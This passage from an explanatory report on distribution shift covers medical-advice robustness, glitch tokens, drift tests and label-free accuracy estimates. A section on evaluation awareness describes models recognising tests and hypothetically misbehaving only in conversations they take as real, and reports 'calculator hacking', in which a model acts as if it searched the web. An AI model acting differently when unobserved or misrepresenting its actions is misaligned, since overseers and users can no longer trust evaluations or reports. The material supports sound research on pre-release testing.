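| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

The overall accuracy of the treatment advice did not change, which is possible because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If five of 100 answers go from right to wrong and five from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same, but five patients now get wrong advice because of how they wrote. A robustness test should therefore count changed answers as well as correct ones.

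Accuracy did fall on a separate set of 1,333 medical cases, where the models had to name the diagnosis. The average drop was between 5 and 9 points, depending on the change and the format of the conversation.

The main weakness of the study is that Llama-3-8B, the smallest of the four models, also rewrote the messages for tone and gender. It may sometimes have altered a symptom or its apparent severity, which could change the right advice. The results for typos, spaces and capitals are more reliable because simple text-editing rules made those changes.

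In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave original and rewritten cases to ten physicians. No physician saw two versions of the same case. On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority 91.7% of the time, slightly more than the individual physicians did (90.5%). Rewriting the cases in a colourful tone lowered GPT-4o's agreement by 10.1 percentage points.

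The researchers then kept only cases where the physicians' majority recommendation was the same for both versions. Averaged over changes of tone and gender, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o and by 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. It fell by only 1.3 points for MedGemma-27B, which had been the least accurate on the original cases. The physicians' own accuracy hardly changed, but the way the researchers had selected the cases largely guaranteed this.

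The two studies found errors in opposite directions. The changed messages led models to recommend less care in the 2025 study, but more unnecessary care in the 2026 study. The evidence that wording affects medical advice is therefore stronger than the evidence for the direction of the effect. Neither study included the strongest models of 2026.

### Measuring unfamiliarity inside a model

A typo is a known change, but how unfamiliar it makes a prompt depends on the model. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, measured this with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to reconstruct a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes for each token (a word or part of a word), from a few of many thousands of "features". For an activation vector x,

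z = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Dz

where z holds the strength of each feature, x̂ is the reconstruction, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training favours accurate reconstructions that use few features. An unfamiliar input should then need more features, need rarer ones, or be harder to reconstruct. The researchers combine these signs in an energy score:

F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖²/s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

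Here s is the median reconstruction error on the autoencoder's training data, and pᵢ is the fraction of that data on which feature i is active. With natural logarithms, a feature of strength 1 adds 4.6 to the score if it is active on 1% of the training data, and nothing if it is active on half.

Suresh and colleagues tested the idea on a known training distribution by training a small language model only on simple stories without typos. The model read one character at a time, so a typo could not change how words were split. When every word contained a typo, the number of active features rose by nearly 30%. With typos in half the words, the mean energy score rose from 527.9 to 568.7.

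When 20% of the words had typos, the scores overlapped heavily with those for clean text, so they were more useful for detecting a change in a whole collection than for identifying individual texts with a few typos.

Evidence also suggests that the score measures something the model still had to learn. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on texts with typos, training on those with scores in the top 30% gave a final loss more than 3% lower than training on those in the bottom 10%.

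They then added typos to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

| Model | Accuracy without typos | Accuracy with typos in 5% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.1% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 91.3% | 86.5% |

GPT-5-thinking-nano still made about 50% more errors, although its written reasoning usually showed that it had noticed the typos. The drops were somewhat smaller on a version of the exam designed to exclude questions that models had seen in training, so part of the original drop may have occurred because typos made memorised questions harder to recognise.

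In Llama, more features became active as typos increased and accuracy fell. But typos split words into different and often more tokens, which alone could activate more features, and the Llama experiment did not control for this, unlike the experiment on the small model. The method also requires access to a model's activations and a good autoencoder for that model. The researchers had neither for the two OpenAI models, so they could only measure how much accuracy fell.

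### Under-trained tokens

Some outliers arise from the way a model divides text. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and the model learns a vector for each token. As *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) explains, developers usually build the tokenizer separately, from a smaller dataset than the model's training data. Suppose a username appears thousands of times in the tokenizer's dataset, but the developers later leave that website out of the model's training data. The username then has its own token, but the model has almost no data from which to learn how to use it.

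A model may produce garbled or invented text when a prompt contains an under-trained token, or glitch token. An ordinary test is unlikely to reveal this. If a token occurs in one prompt in a million, a random test of 1,000 prompts has about a 0.1% chance of including it.

A model's vocabulary is finite, so developers can check every token in it, which is impossible for most kinds of outlier. *Fishing for Magikarp* looks for suspicious tokens in the model's weights and then confirms them with prompts. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) analysed 7,895 glitch tokens from ten models, three of them commercial, and used the tendency of their vectors to cluster to find more.

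Researchers are still studying glitch tokens. *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes repairing them without retraining the model, by splitting the affected text differently. Most glitch tokens rarely appear in ordinary text, so the number in a vocabulary is a poor measure of their effect on users. They are a greater concern where people can deliberately insert them.

### Test prompts that models can recognise

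The tests described so far vary the wording or source of prompts. A prompt can also differ from real use by looking like a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, studied it in OpenAI's own models. They gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of tests and of real ChatGPT conversations and asked it to identify which were tests. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of the real conversations. The main clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called "solution.py".

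If a model can easily tell test prompts from real ones, that is evidence of distribution shift even if it behaves the same in both settings, because the two sets of prompts must come from different populations. If the model behaves differently, the test result can be badly wrong. In an extreme case, a model might misbehave in 2% of the conversations it takes to be real and in none that it takes to be tests. If it recognises 99% of test prompts, it will misbehave in 0.02% of them. If it mistakes 5.38% of real conversations for tests, it will misbehave in 1.9% of real conversations, about 95 times as often as in testing.

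Other studies find that models can distinguish tests from real use, though less accurately. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts on which the best AUROC was 0.83, or 0.95 for tasks where models use tools. Using the same question wording for every model can understate the AUROC by up to 0.08. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of six open models. The classifiers separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7.

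In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models that were told they were talking to real users still put the probability of a test at 15% to 55%. These estimates alone do not show that the models recognised the tests, because a model could answer 40% for every prompt, real or not. A study of evaluation awareness therefore needs real conversations for comparison.

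The UK's AI Security Institute obtained such a comparison from its staff's everyday work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates two sources of clues that a model is being tested, the test environment and the task itself. Evaluators can make an environment more realistic, but some tasks may always look like tests because they involve high-stakes situations in which people do not yet use these models.

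### Evaluations built from real conversations

Evaluators can make test prompts realistic by simulating users. They often ask an AI assistant to play the user, but assistants imitate people poorly. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) instead trained models to play the user with messages that real users had written. Assistants did worse in conversations with these models than with assistants playing the user, so testing a model with an assistant as the user can make it look better than it is.

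Developers with access to real conversations can replay them with a new model. Williams and colleagues took random conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next answer. Other models then checked the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers used the rates to predict how often each kind would occur after release. They tried this on several releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, with about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the predictions before looking at the actual rates after release.

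The replayed conversations were much closer to real use than ordinary tests were. Their rates on all three measures of evaluation awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real traffic. When the true rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, replaying predicted the direction of the change correctly in 84% of cases. OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts covers only misbehaviour that involves disallowed content. For this kind of misbehaviour, replaying predicted the direction correctly in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

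For GPT-5.4, simply assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model was about as accurate overall as replaying. Replaying did better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Among the 11 kinds whose rates changed substantially, it did better for 8. Replaying is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

The largest error concerned what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the difference came from how the simulation ran the model and its tools rather than from changes in users' prompts, since the largest errors remained when the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. They estimate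 that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect simulation. A realistic test of a model with tools therefore needs realistic tool responses as well as realistic prompts.

Outside researchers do not have OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with 100,000 conversations from WildChat for each of three models. The predictions were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The predictions were right about which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Prompts from 2023 and 2024 were therefore still somewhat useful for judging models released two years later, at least for ordinary chat with OpenAI's products.

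These results come from a developer that tested its own models and graded them with another of its models. They also exclude business customers, conversations with attached files, and use through OpenAI's programming interface, so the predicted rates may not apply to those cases. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on workshops and published research, recommends continued measurement after release because controlled tests can't reproduce all the conditions of real use.

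Random samples of real conversations are also a poor way to find very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Evaluators still need prompts designed to provoke such failures, even if models can recognise those prompts as tests.

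## Detecting that the inputs have changed, and finding the cause

Once a model is in use, new inputs arrive every day, but the right answers often come late. A bank may learn that a borrower has defaulted only months after making the loan. Developers can compare the new inputs with older ones straight away, using a two-sample test, which is a statistical test of whether two sets of data come from the same population. The usual procedure has five steps:

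1. Choose a reference sample, such as the data behind the model's last trusted test score, and a sample of recent inputs.
2. Reduce each input to a few numbers. Even a tiny colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and two-sample tests get weaker as they have to compare more values at once.
3. Run the test. It gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both samples came from the same population. A common threshold is 5%.
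4. If there are several tests, make the threshold stricter.
5. If the difference is significant, find out which features or inputs account for it.

The reference sample shouldn't contain the model's training examples. Models are usually more confident on those, so their outputs would look different on new data even without a shift. The reference sample should also cover the normal variation in the data. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, scanned a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol, and their tests spiked at a point where they had introduced no change. They attribute the spike to daytime traffic patterns.

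A reference that moves with the data, such as last week's inputs, adapts to seasonal patterns but can miss slow changes. If the share of night images rises by one percentage point a week, each week's inputs look much like the previous week's, even though the share rises by 52 points over a year.

### Three two-sample tests

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares one feature at a time. For every value z, it takes the share of each sample at or below z, and its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

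D = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

If 40% of the reference patients are 60 or younger, compared with 25% of the new patients, the two cumulative distributions differ by 0.15 at age 60. The KS statistic D is the largest such difference, so it is at least 0.15. The test works for a distribution of any shape, but it compares one feature at a time, so it cannot detect a change in how features relate. If height and weight stopped being correlated but each kept its own distribution, running a KS test on each would not reveal the change.

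Running many KS tests also produces false alarms. With 20 independent features and a 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to 0.25%, which keeps the overall chance at or below 5% even if the features are related. But a change in one feature then has to be larger for the test to detect it.

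Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the features together. It starts from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two points are:

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ)

The kernel is 1 for identical points and close to 0 for distant ones. A common choice for σ is the median distance between points. The statistic compares the average similarity within each sample to the average similarity between them:

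MMD² = mean k(old, old′) + mean k(new, new′) − 2 × mean k(old, new)

If the average similarity is 0.6 within each sample and 0.5 between them, MMD² is 0.2. To test whether chance could explain this value, the analyst pools the two samples, divides the pool at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates MMD². The analyst repeats this many times, and the p-value is the share of random divisions that give at least 0.2. The calculation compares every pair of points, so ten times as much data takes about a hundred times as long.

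The last of the three tests trains a model, called a domain classifier, to distinguish old inputs from new ones. The analyst trains it on half of each sample and measures its accuracy on the other half. If nothing has changed, its accuracy should be about 50%. With 1,000 held-out inputs, half of them old, an accuracy above about 53.1% is significant at the 5% level. The classifier also ranks inputs by how confidently it classifies them as new, so developers can look at the most typical examples of the change.

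### Which method detects the most shifts

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) paired these tests with different ways of reducing the data and compared the combinations on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They changed 10%, 50% or all of the test images by adding noise, by rotating, moving and enlarging them, or by making small alterations designed to fool a classifier. They also removed images of one class and combined some of these changes. The table shows the share of all these shifts that each method detected.

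| What the test compares | Test | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's class probabilities | KS | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels | KS | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Raw pixels | MMD | 14% | 28% | 55% | not run |
| 32 numbers from an untrained network | MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Old images with new | Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

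The best method used the outputs of an ordinary image classifier. The classifier gives each image ten probabilities, one per class, and the researchers ran a KS test on each of the ten with a Bonferroni correction. Developers who already have a classifier can therefore use it to detect shifts without training anything new.

This method's detection rate varied widely around the average, depending on the shift. It detected 54% of large shifts with 20 images, but needed 10,000 images to detect 54% of small ones. When the researchers removed some or all of the images of one class, it detected the change in 7% of trials with 200 images and in 70% with 10,000.

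Rabanser and colleagues also found a shift that they had not introduced. MNIST's original training and test sets are supposed to come from the same population, but the tests detected a difference. Many of the images that the domain classifier ranked as most unusual were sixes, and the researchers looked more closely and found that the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. The difference didn't noticeably harm the model's accuracy.

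Pullu and colleagues later reproduced the detection rates of three of the weaker methods to within 3 to 5 percentage points on average. They did not repeat the KS test on class probabilities, so they did not check the main result. Other researchers have built on that result; *Half-KFN* (2024), a detector for slight covariate shifts, also starts from a classifier's probabilities.

With more data, the domain classifier can work better than other tests. In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) simulated changes in patient mix and image quality, using 130,486 retinal photographs and a model that grades diabetic eye disease. They compared a domain classifier with KS tests that used the grading model and with a version of MMD that learns its own kernel. The domain classifier did best overall. With 500 training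 images and 500 test images, it detected every shift towards lower-quality images or patients with other illnesses.

A change in the proportion of men and women among the patients was much harder to detect, because people cannot see a patient's sex in a photograph of the retina. The domain classifier needed 30,000 training images to detect this change in 79% of trials, and the other two methods never detected it. When Koch and colleagues replaced the classifier's large network with a small one, its detection rate for a change in image quality fell from 100% to 18%. A domain classifier that finds no difference may therefore be too weak to find one.

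No test is best for every kind of change. *ASK-NN* (2026), which proposes a test for detecting shifts in language, first compared several tests on data simulated from bell curves. MMD was among the best when the mean moved, but the new test did best when only the spread changed.

Whether a test detects a change also depends on whether it compares a model's internal numbers or its outputs. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) monitored two chest X-ray models. Each model turns an image into 1,024 internal numbers and calculates its outputs as weighted sums of them, so some changes to the internal numbers cancel out. The researchers made six such changes, none of which altered any output. An MMD test on a summary of the internal numbers raised an alarm all six times, while the same test on the outputs never did. On images with changes such as blur,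 noise or rotation, the alarm rates were 97% for the internal numbers and 52% for the outputs.

Testing a model's outputs avoids alarms about input changes that don't affect them, but it will miss a new kind of patient if the model wrongly gives these patients its usual mix of outputs. Testing both the inputs and the outputs and comparing the results is more informative than either test alone.

### Why sample size affects what an alarm means

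A KS test at the 5% level flags any gap above roughly 1.36 × √(2/n), where n is the number of points in each sample.

| Points in each sample | Smallest gap that the test flags |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.061 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 |
| 100,000 | 0.0061 |

Suppose a KS test monitors image brightness for the earlier classifier, which is right on 95% of day images and 60% of night images. Suppose also that every night image is darker than every day image. With 100,000 images in each sample, the test raises an alarm if the share of night images rises from 10% to 10.7%, a real change that lowers accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point. With 100 images in each sample, the share can rise from 10% to 29% without an alarm, although accuracy falls by almost 7 points.

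A p-value is therefore a poor measure of how much a shift matters. Developers should decide in advance how large a gap would concern them, then collect enough data to detect it. In this example, to catch a one-point loss of accuracy, they need to detect a 2.9-point rise in the share of night images. The threshold falls to that level with about 4,400 images in each sample, but detecting the rise reliably takes more images. For most real shifts, nobody knows the accuracy on each kind of input so precisely, so developers have to estimate the loss of accuracy separately.

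These calculations assume independent data points, so related ones, such as frames from the same drive, can cause false alarms.

Repeating a test has the same effect as testing many features. A daily test at the 5% level gives about 18 false alarms a year. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with 14 features and no shift. One of the methods was the population stability index (PSI), which is common in banking. It divides a feature's values into bins and adds up, over all the bins,

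(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

A population stability index (PSI) above 0.2 conventionally counts as a shift, but random variation alone raises PSI when samples are small. With 50 data points a day, PSI triggered an alarm on all 30 days. With 200 points, it triggered one on 1.6 days on average, and with 300 or more, it triggered none. With ten bins, 50 new points and a large reference sample, the average PSI is about 0.18 even if nothing has changed, so at least one of 14 features will almost certainly exceed 0.2.

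Singh also concludes that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms from the other tests, but the study's tables show the same number with and without it. The KS test raised an alarm on fewer than one day in 30 in both cases. Without a correction, 14 independent tests a day should have raised alarms on about 15 days in 30, so the software may have applied a correction both times.

*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends control charts for monitoring medical models. A control chart plots a statistic over time with limits that show its normal range. The hospital investigates only when the statistic crosses a limit, and it sets the limits to keep the rate of false alarms acceptably low.

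Irrelevant features can also cause constant alarms. When Pullu and colleagues ran KS tests on 11 columns of the Trendyol table, the tests raised an alarm in every segment, including those the researchers hadn't changed. Two columns held identification numbers, one with about 5.9 million different values, and their gap was always about 0.20. The change the researchers had introduced produced a gap of only 0.06 in another column. The samples were so large that any gap above about 0.02 would have triggered an alarm, even with a Bonferroni correction. The researchers had also compared the first rows of each segment instead of random ones, and they don't know how much of the gap this caused. Removing identification numbers and sampling at random are sensible precautions either way.

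### When the right answers change but the inputs do not

No test on the inputs can detect a pure concept shift, such as the swapped cat and dog labels in the earlier example. Monitoring the model's predictions doesn't help either, because an unchanged model gives the same predictions for the same inputs. To detect the shift, developers need labels or other evidence of the real outcomes.

Pullu and colleagues tested methods for detecting change on 20 artificial data streams, in five families, in which only the rule for assigning labels changed. Tests that checked each column separately detected nothing in four of the families. In the fifth, they reacted to a quirk in how the data generator encoded the classes. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and three other tests that compared inputs and labels together detected the change in every family. They may have succeeded partly because the new rule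 changed how common each label was, which counting the labels could also have shown.

The researchers then added artificial labels to the Trendyol table and changed some of them without changing the inputs. When about 5% to 10% of the labels had changed, a fast approximation of MMD flagged 80.4% of the affected segments and 3.2% of the others. When fewer than 0.6% had changed, it flagged none of the affected segments. The 3.2% figure is probably somewhat too low, because the researchers used some of the same unaffected segments to set the threshold.

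### A changed population or a fault in the data pipeline

When a test detects a change, developers need to find the cause, and one approach is to identify the type of shift. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) proposes a method that distinguishes changes in how common a disease is from changes in the images, such as those caused by a new scanner. With 500 images, or 250 examinations in a mammography dataset, the method correctly identified changes in image acquisition 89% of the time on average. When both disease prevalence and image acquisition had changed, it was right in 77% to 100% of cases with 1,000 images, depending on the dataset.

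The right response to a shift depends on its cause as well as its type. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a change in the population from a fault in the data pipeline, the software that collects and prepares a model's inputs. If the population has changed, the model may need retraining, but if the pipeline is at fault, developers should repair it, because retraining would teach the model to rely on faulty data.

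Their main example is a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Suppose that 20% of subscribers normally have no listening activity and half of them leave, while 10% of active subscribers leave. In total, 18% leave. One week, the data show no activity for 60% of subscribers, which could have two causes:

- People may really be listening less. If inactive subscribers still leave at the same rate as before, 34% of all subscribers will now leave.
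- The software may have failed to match half of the active subscribers with their listening records and entered zero for them. Their behaviour is the same as before, so 18% of all subscribers will still leave.

The activity column looks the same in both cases, so a two-sample test on it cannot tell them apart. But half of the subscribers with a zero will leave in the first case, and only 23% will in the second, because most of them are still listening. The fault therefore looks like a concept shift in the recorded data, although the relationship between real activity and leaving is unchanged.

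X stands for a subscriber's real features and X* for the recorded ones. A population change alters P(X, Y), and a pipeline fault alters P(X* | X), the probability of each recorded value given the real one.

An estimate of the model's performance can be worse than no estimate if it assumes the wrong cause. Leest and colleagues tried two existing methods on the music data. Importance weighting assumes that the population has changed, while optimal transport, as they used it, assumes that the recorded values have changed but the outcomes have not. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1.

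| Actual change | Assuming no change in performance | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Listening records fail to match | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

### Reproducing the change on labelled data

To solve this, the researchers take older labeled data, reproduce both kinds of change in it, and run the model on the altered data.

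Weighting the old data reproduces a population change. In the music example, each inactive subscriber in the old data gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and each active one a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Damaging the old data in the same way as the fault reproduces a pipeline fault, which in this example would mean setting the activity of a random half of the active subscribers to zero and leaving the labels unchanged.

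To reproduce a fault, developers need records of how the pipeline produced each value. Leest and colleagues give instructions for six common faults.

| Fault | What to record | How to reproduce it in the old data |
|---|---|---|
| One field is missing, such as age | How often the field is empty | Empty it equally often, then fill the gaps as the pipeline does |
| A link to another table fails | Whether the link worked for each row | Remove all the values from that table for the same share of rows |
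| A daily summary stops updating | The age of the summary | Use older summaries from the archive |
| Recent events arrive late | The length of the delay | Remove the latest events and recalculate the features |
| A conversion rule changes, such as the list of payment codes | The values before and after conversion | Convert the old values in the new way |
| An update reaches only some rows | The version used for each row | Apply each version to the same share of rows |

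When both kinds of change occur together, developers should calculate the weights only from data the fault has not affected. These could be other columns, such as the subscriber's country, or the rows where the records matched correctly. Weighting by country reproduces a change in where subscribers live, but it can't show that people within each country are listening less.

Developers estimate the gain from a repair by running the model twice on the reweighted old data, once with all the current faults and once with the selected fault removed, and taking the difference between the results.

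Leest and colleagues tested the method on 12 public datasets with different populations and on three with data from different periods, covering subscriptions, trip durations and loans. They introduced the faults themselves, so they could measure the true effects. The table shows the average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, when data were missing.

| What the test reproduced | 12 public datasets | Subscriptions | Loans |
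|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.4 | 13.5 | 6.7 |
| Population change only | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Pipeline fault only | 2.7 | 12.3 | 5.6 |
| Both | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Reproducing both changes usually gave the best estimate. One exception was the F1 score on loans with missing data, where assuming no change in performance gave a smaller error (2.9 points) than reproducing both changes (3.4 points). The estimated gain from a repair, however, was closer to the true gain for every dataset, type of fault and performance measure when the test also reproduced the population change.

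The researchers also simulated 12 weeks of the subscription model with five faults and labels that arrived after 37 days. In week 6, the most valuable repair was to a changed list of payment codes. The link to subscribers' profiles also failed for many rows that week, but repairing it would have gained little. In week 9, the most valuable repair was to correct the units of the payment amounts. The test identified this repair only when it also reproduced the population change; otherwise, the repair appeared slightly harmful. In week 12, updating an old activity summary would have lowered the F1 score, because the model would then have found fewer of the subscribers who were about to leave.

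In week 8, the method missed a sharp fall in performance. The share of subscribers who left had nearly doubled in a week, and the researchers could not establish why. Neither the weights nor the reproduced faults captured the effect.

Real pipelines are likely to be harder to analyse than these experiments. In most of the experiments, the researchers assumed that developers had already identified every fault and had the records needed to reproduce it. When they introduced four faults at once and left some unidentified, the errors grew with each fault that was missing from the test. They did not examine what happens when developers identify the wrong fault.

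## Estimating accuracy on changed data without labels

Rerunning a model on altered old data shows its current accuracy only if developers know what has changed. The right answers often arrive late or never, leaving developers with just the new inputs and the model's answers. Several methods are designed to estimate accuracy from these alone.

### Why no method works for every shift

The accuracy of a model f on new data is

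accuracy = ∫ P_new(y = f(x) | x) p_new(x) dx

The new inputs show how common each input is, p_new(x), but not the probability of each right answer for a given input, P_new(y | x). The same inputs and model answers are consistent with an accuracy of 100%, if every right answer matches the model's, or 0%, if none does. Any method that uses only the inputs and the model's answers gives the same estimate in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one.

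*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result. Even someone with perfect knowledge of the old population and the new inputs cannot work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data unless an assumption about the shift completely determines P_new(y | x). Knowing P_new(y | x) would also be enough to build the best possible classifier for the new data, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as building that classifier.

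Even a choice between two common assumptions can matter a lot. Suppose a clinic's model diagnoses flu in every patient with a fever and in nobody else. In the old data, half the patients had flu, and 90% of those with flu and 30% of the others had a fever, so the model was right 80% of the time. The share of patients with a fever then rises from 60% to 84%, which could have two causes:

- There may be a flu outbreak, which is a label shift. In that case 90% of patients now have flu, and the model's accuracy is 88%.
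- The clinic may have asked people without a fever to stay at home, which is a covariate shift. In that case 75% of patients with a fever have flu, as before, and the model's accuracy is 77%.

Different causes of a shift can produce the same new inputs, so every method that gives a single accuracy estimate without labels relies on an assumption about the cause, whether or not its developers state it.

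### Estimates from the model's confidence

Most classifiers give a probability for each possible answer, and the highest probability is the model's confidence. If confidence always matched accuracy, the average confidence on new data would be a good estimate of accuracy. In practice, average confidence is usually too high, as Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) found for image classifiers in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*.

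They propose using the difference of confidences (DoC) instead:

DoC = average confidence on familiar data − average confidence on new data

estimated accuracy = accuracy on familiar data − DoC

For example, suppose a model has 90% accuracy and 95% average confidence on familiar data, and its average confidence falls to 82% on new data. Subtracting this 13-point fall from the 90% accuracy gives an estimated accuracy of 77% on the new data. The estimate is correct only if the model is overconfident by five points on the new data, as it is on the familiar data.

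Developers can also use labelled examples of other shifts to learn how much accuracy falls for each point the model's confidence drops. Guillory and colleagues fitted this relation on synthetic corruptions and tested it on natural shifts, where its estimates had over 46% less error than those of other methods. Maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic used in two-sample tests, did not reliably predict accuracy, so how far the inputs have shifted is a poor guide to how much accuracy has fallen.

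Average thresholded confidence (ATC), the method that Garg and colleagues propose, counts low-confidence answers instead of averaging:

1. Run the model on labelled validation data from the familiar population, and measure its error rate.
2. Find the confidence threshold below which the share of cases equals that error rate.
3. Run the model on the new, unlabelled data. The share of cases below the same threshold is the estimated error rate.

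If a model is right on 900 of 1,000 validation cases, the threshold goes just above the confidence of the 100 least confident answers, for example at 62%. If the model's confidence is below 62% on 500 of 2,000 new cases (25%), the estimated accuracy is 75%.

The estimate is exact whenever the number of right answers below the threshold equals the number of wrong answers above it. If there are more wrong answers above the threshold than right answers below it, the estimate is too high. Suppose 200 of the 500 low-confidence answers are right, but 450 of the other 1,500 are wrong. The model then makes 300 + 450 = 750 errors, so its accuracy is 62.5%, compared with the estimate of 75%.

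Garg and colleagues prove that ATC works for a simple classifier that relies partly on a shortcut. Suppose, for example, that a vehicle classifier adds up evidence from shape and colour. Shape always favours the right answer, with a strength spread evenly between 1 and 13. Colour has a strength of 5 but sometimes favours the wrong answer. When colour is misleading, the total lies between −4 and 8, and the model is wrong when the total is negative, which is a third of these cases. Confidence depends only on how far the total is from zero, so with a threshold of 2, the cases between −2 and 2 fall below it, and these are also a third of the misleading cases. When colour favours the right answer, the total is at least 6, so the model is always right and no case falls below the threshold. The estimate is therefore exact whatever share of vehicles have misleading colours.

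But suppose fog weakens the evidence from shape, so that its strength never exceeds 6. The totals for misleading colours now run from −4 to 1. The model is wrong in 80% of these cases, but only 60% fall below the threshold, so the estimated accuracy is too high.

### Estimates from agreement between models

Measuring how often two models agree on new data requires no labels. The simplest way to estimate a model's error rate from this is to train two copies with different random starting points and use the share of cases on which they disagree.

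Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a more general relation. Developers need labels to fit the line that Miller and colleagues found between accuracy on familiar data and on changed data. Baek and colleagues discovered that agreement between pairs of neural networks usually follows almost the same line:

Φ⁻¹(agreement on new data) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(agreement on familiar data) + b

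Developers can therefore fit a and b to the agreement of several pairs of models, then use the same line to estimate a model's accuracy on the new data from its known accuracy on familiar data. For the later satellite images in WILDS, a was 0.954 and b was −0.121, so a model with 60% accuracy on familiar images would get an estimate of 54.8%. The line fitted to the models' true accuracies gives 53.1%, so the estimate would be 1.7 points too high. Where the relation held, Baek and colleagues report an average error of at most two points.

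The method also gives a warning when it is likely to fail. On tumour images from a new hospital, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line (R² of 0.26 and 0.23, respectively). Developers can measure agreement without labels, so they can discard the estimate when agreement is scattered. This is only an observed pattern, though. Two models that rely on the same shortcut can agree on the same wrong answers, and their agreement could still follow a straight line.

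A developer with only one model has to train more models to measure agreement. The match between the accuracy and agreement lines also held only for neural networks. For methods such as random forests, accuracy could follow one line while agreement followed another.

### How accurate the estimates are

Garg and colleagues compared the average error of several estimates, in percentage points, after adjusting each model's confidence on familiar data.

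| New data | Average confidence | DoC | Disagreement between two copies | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, synthetic corruptions | 8.5 | 7.9 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Product reviews by new users | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

The last row covers changes such as training a classifier to recognise dogs using some breeds and testing it on others. ATC was the best method there, but its average error of 11 points is too large for most decisions. In a related comparison on new subtypes, fitting DoC to labelled data from other shifts reduced its error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC's error was only 10.2 points without such fitting.

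A larger comparison followed in October 2025. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten methods on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they measured how well each method ranked the models, using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

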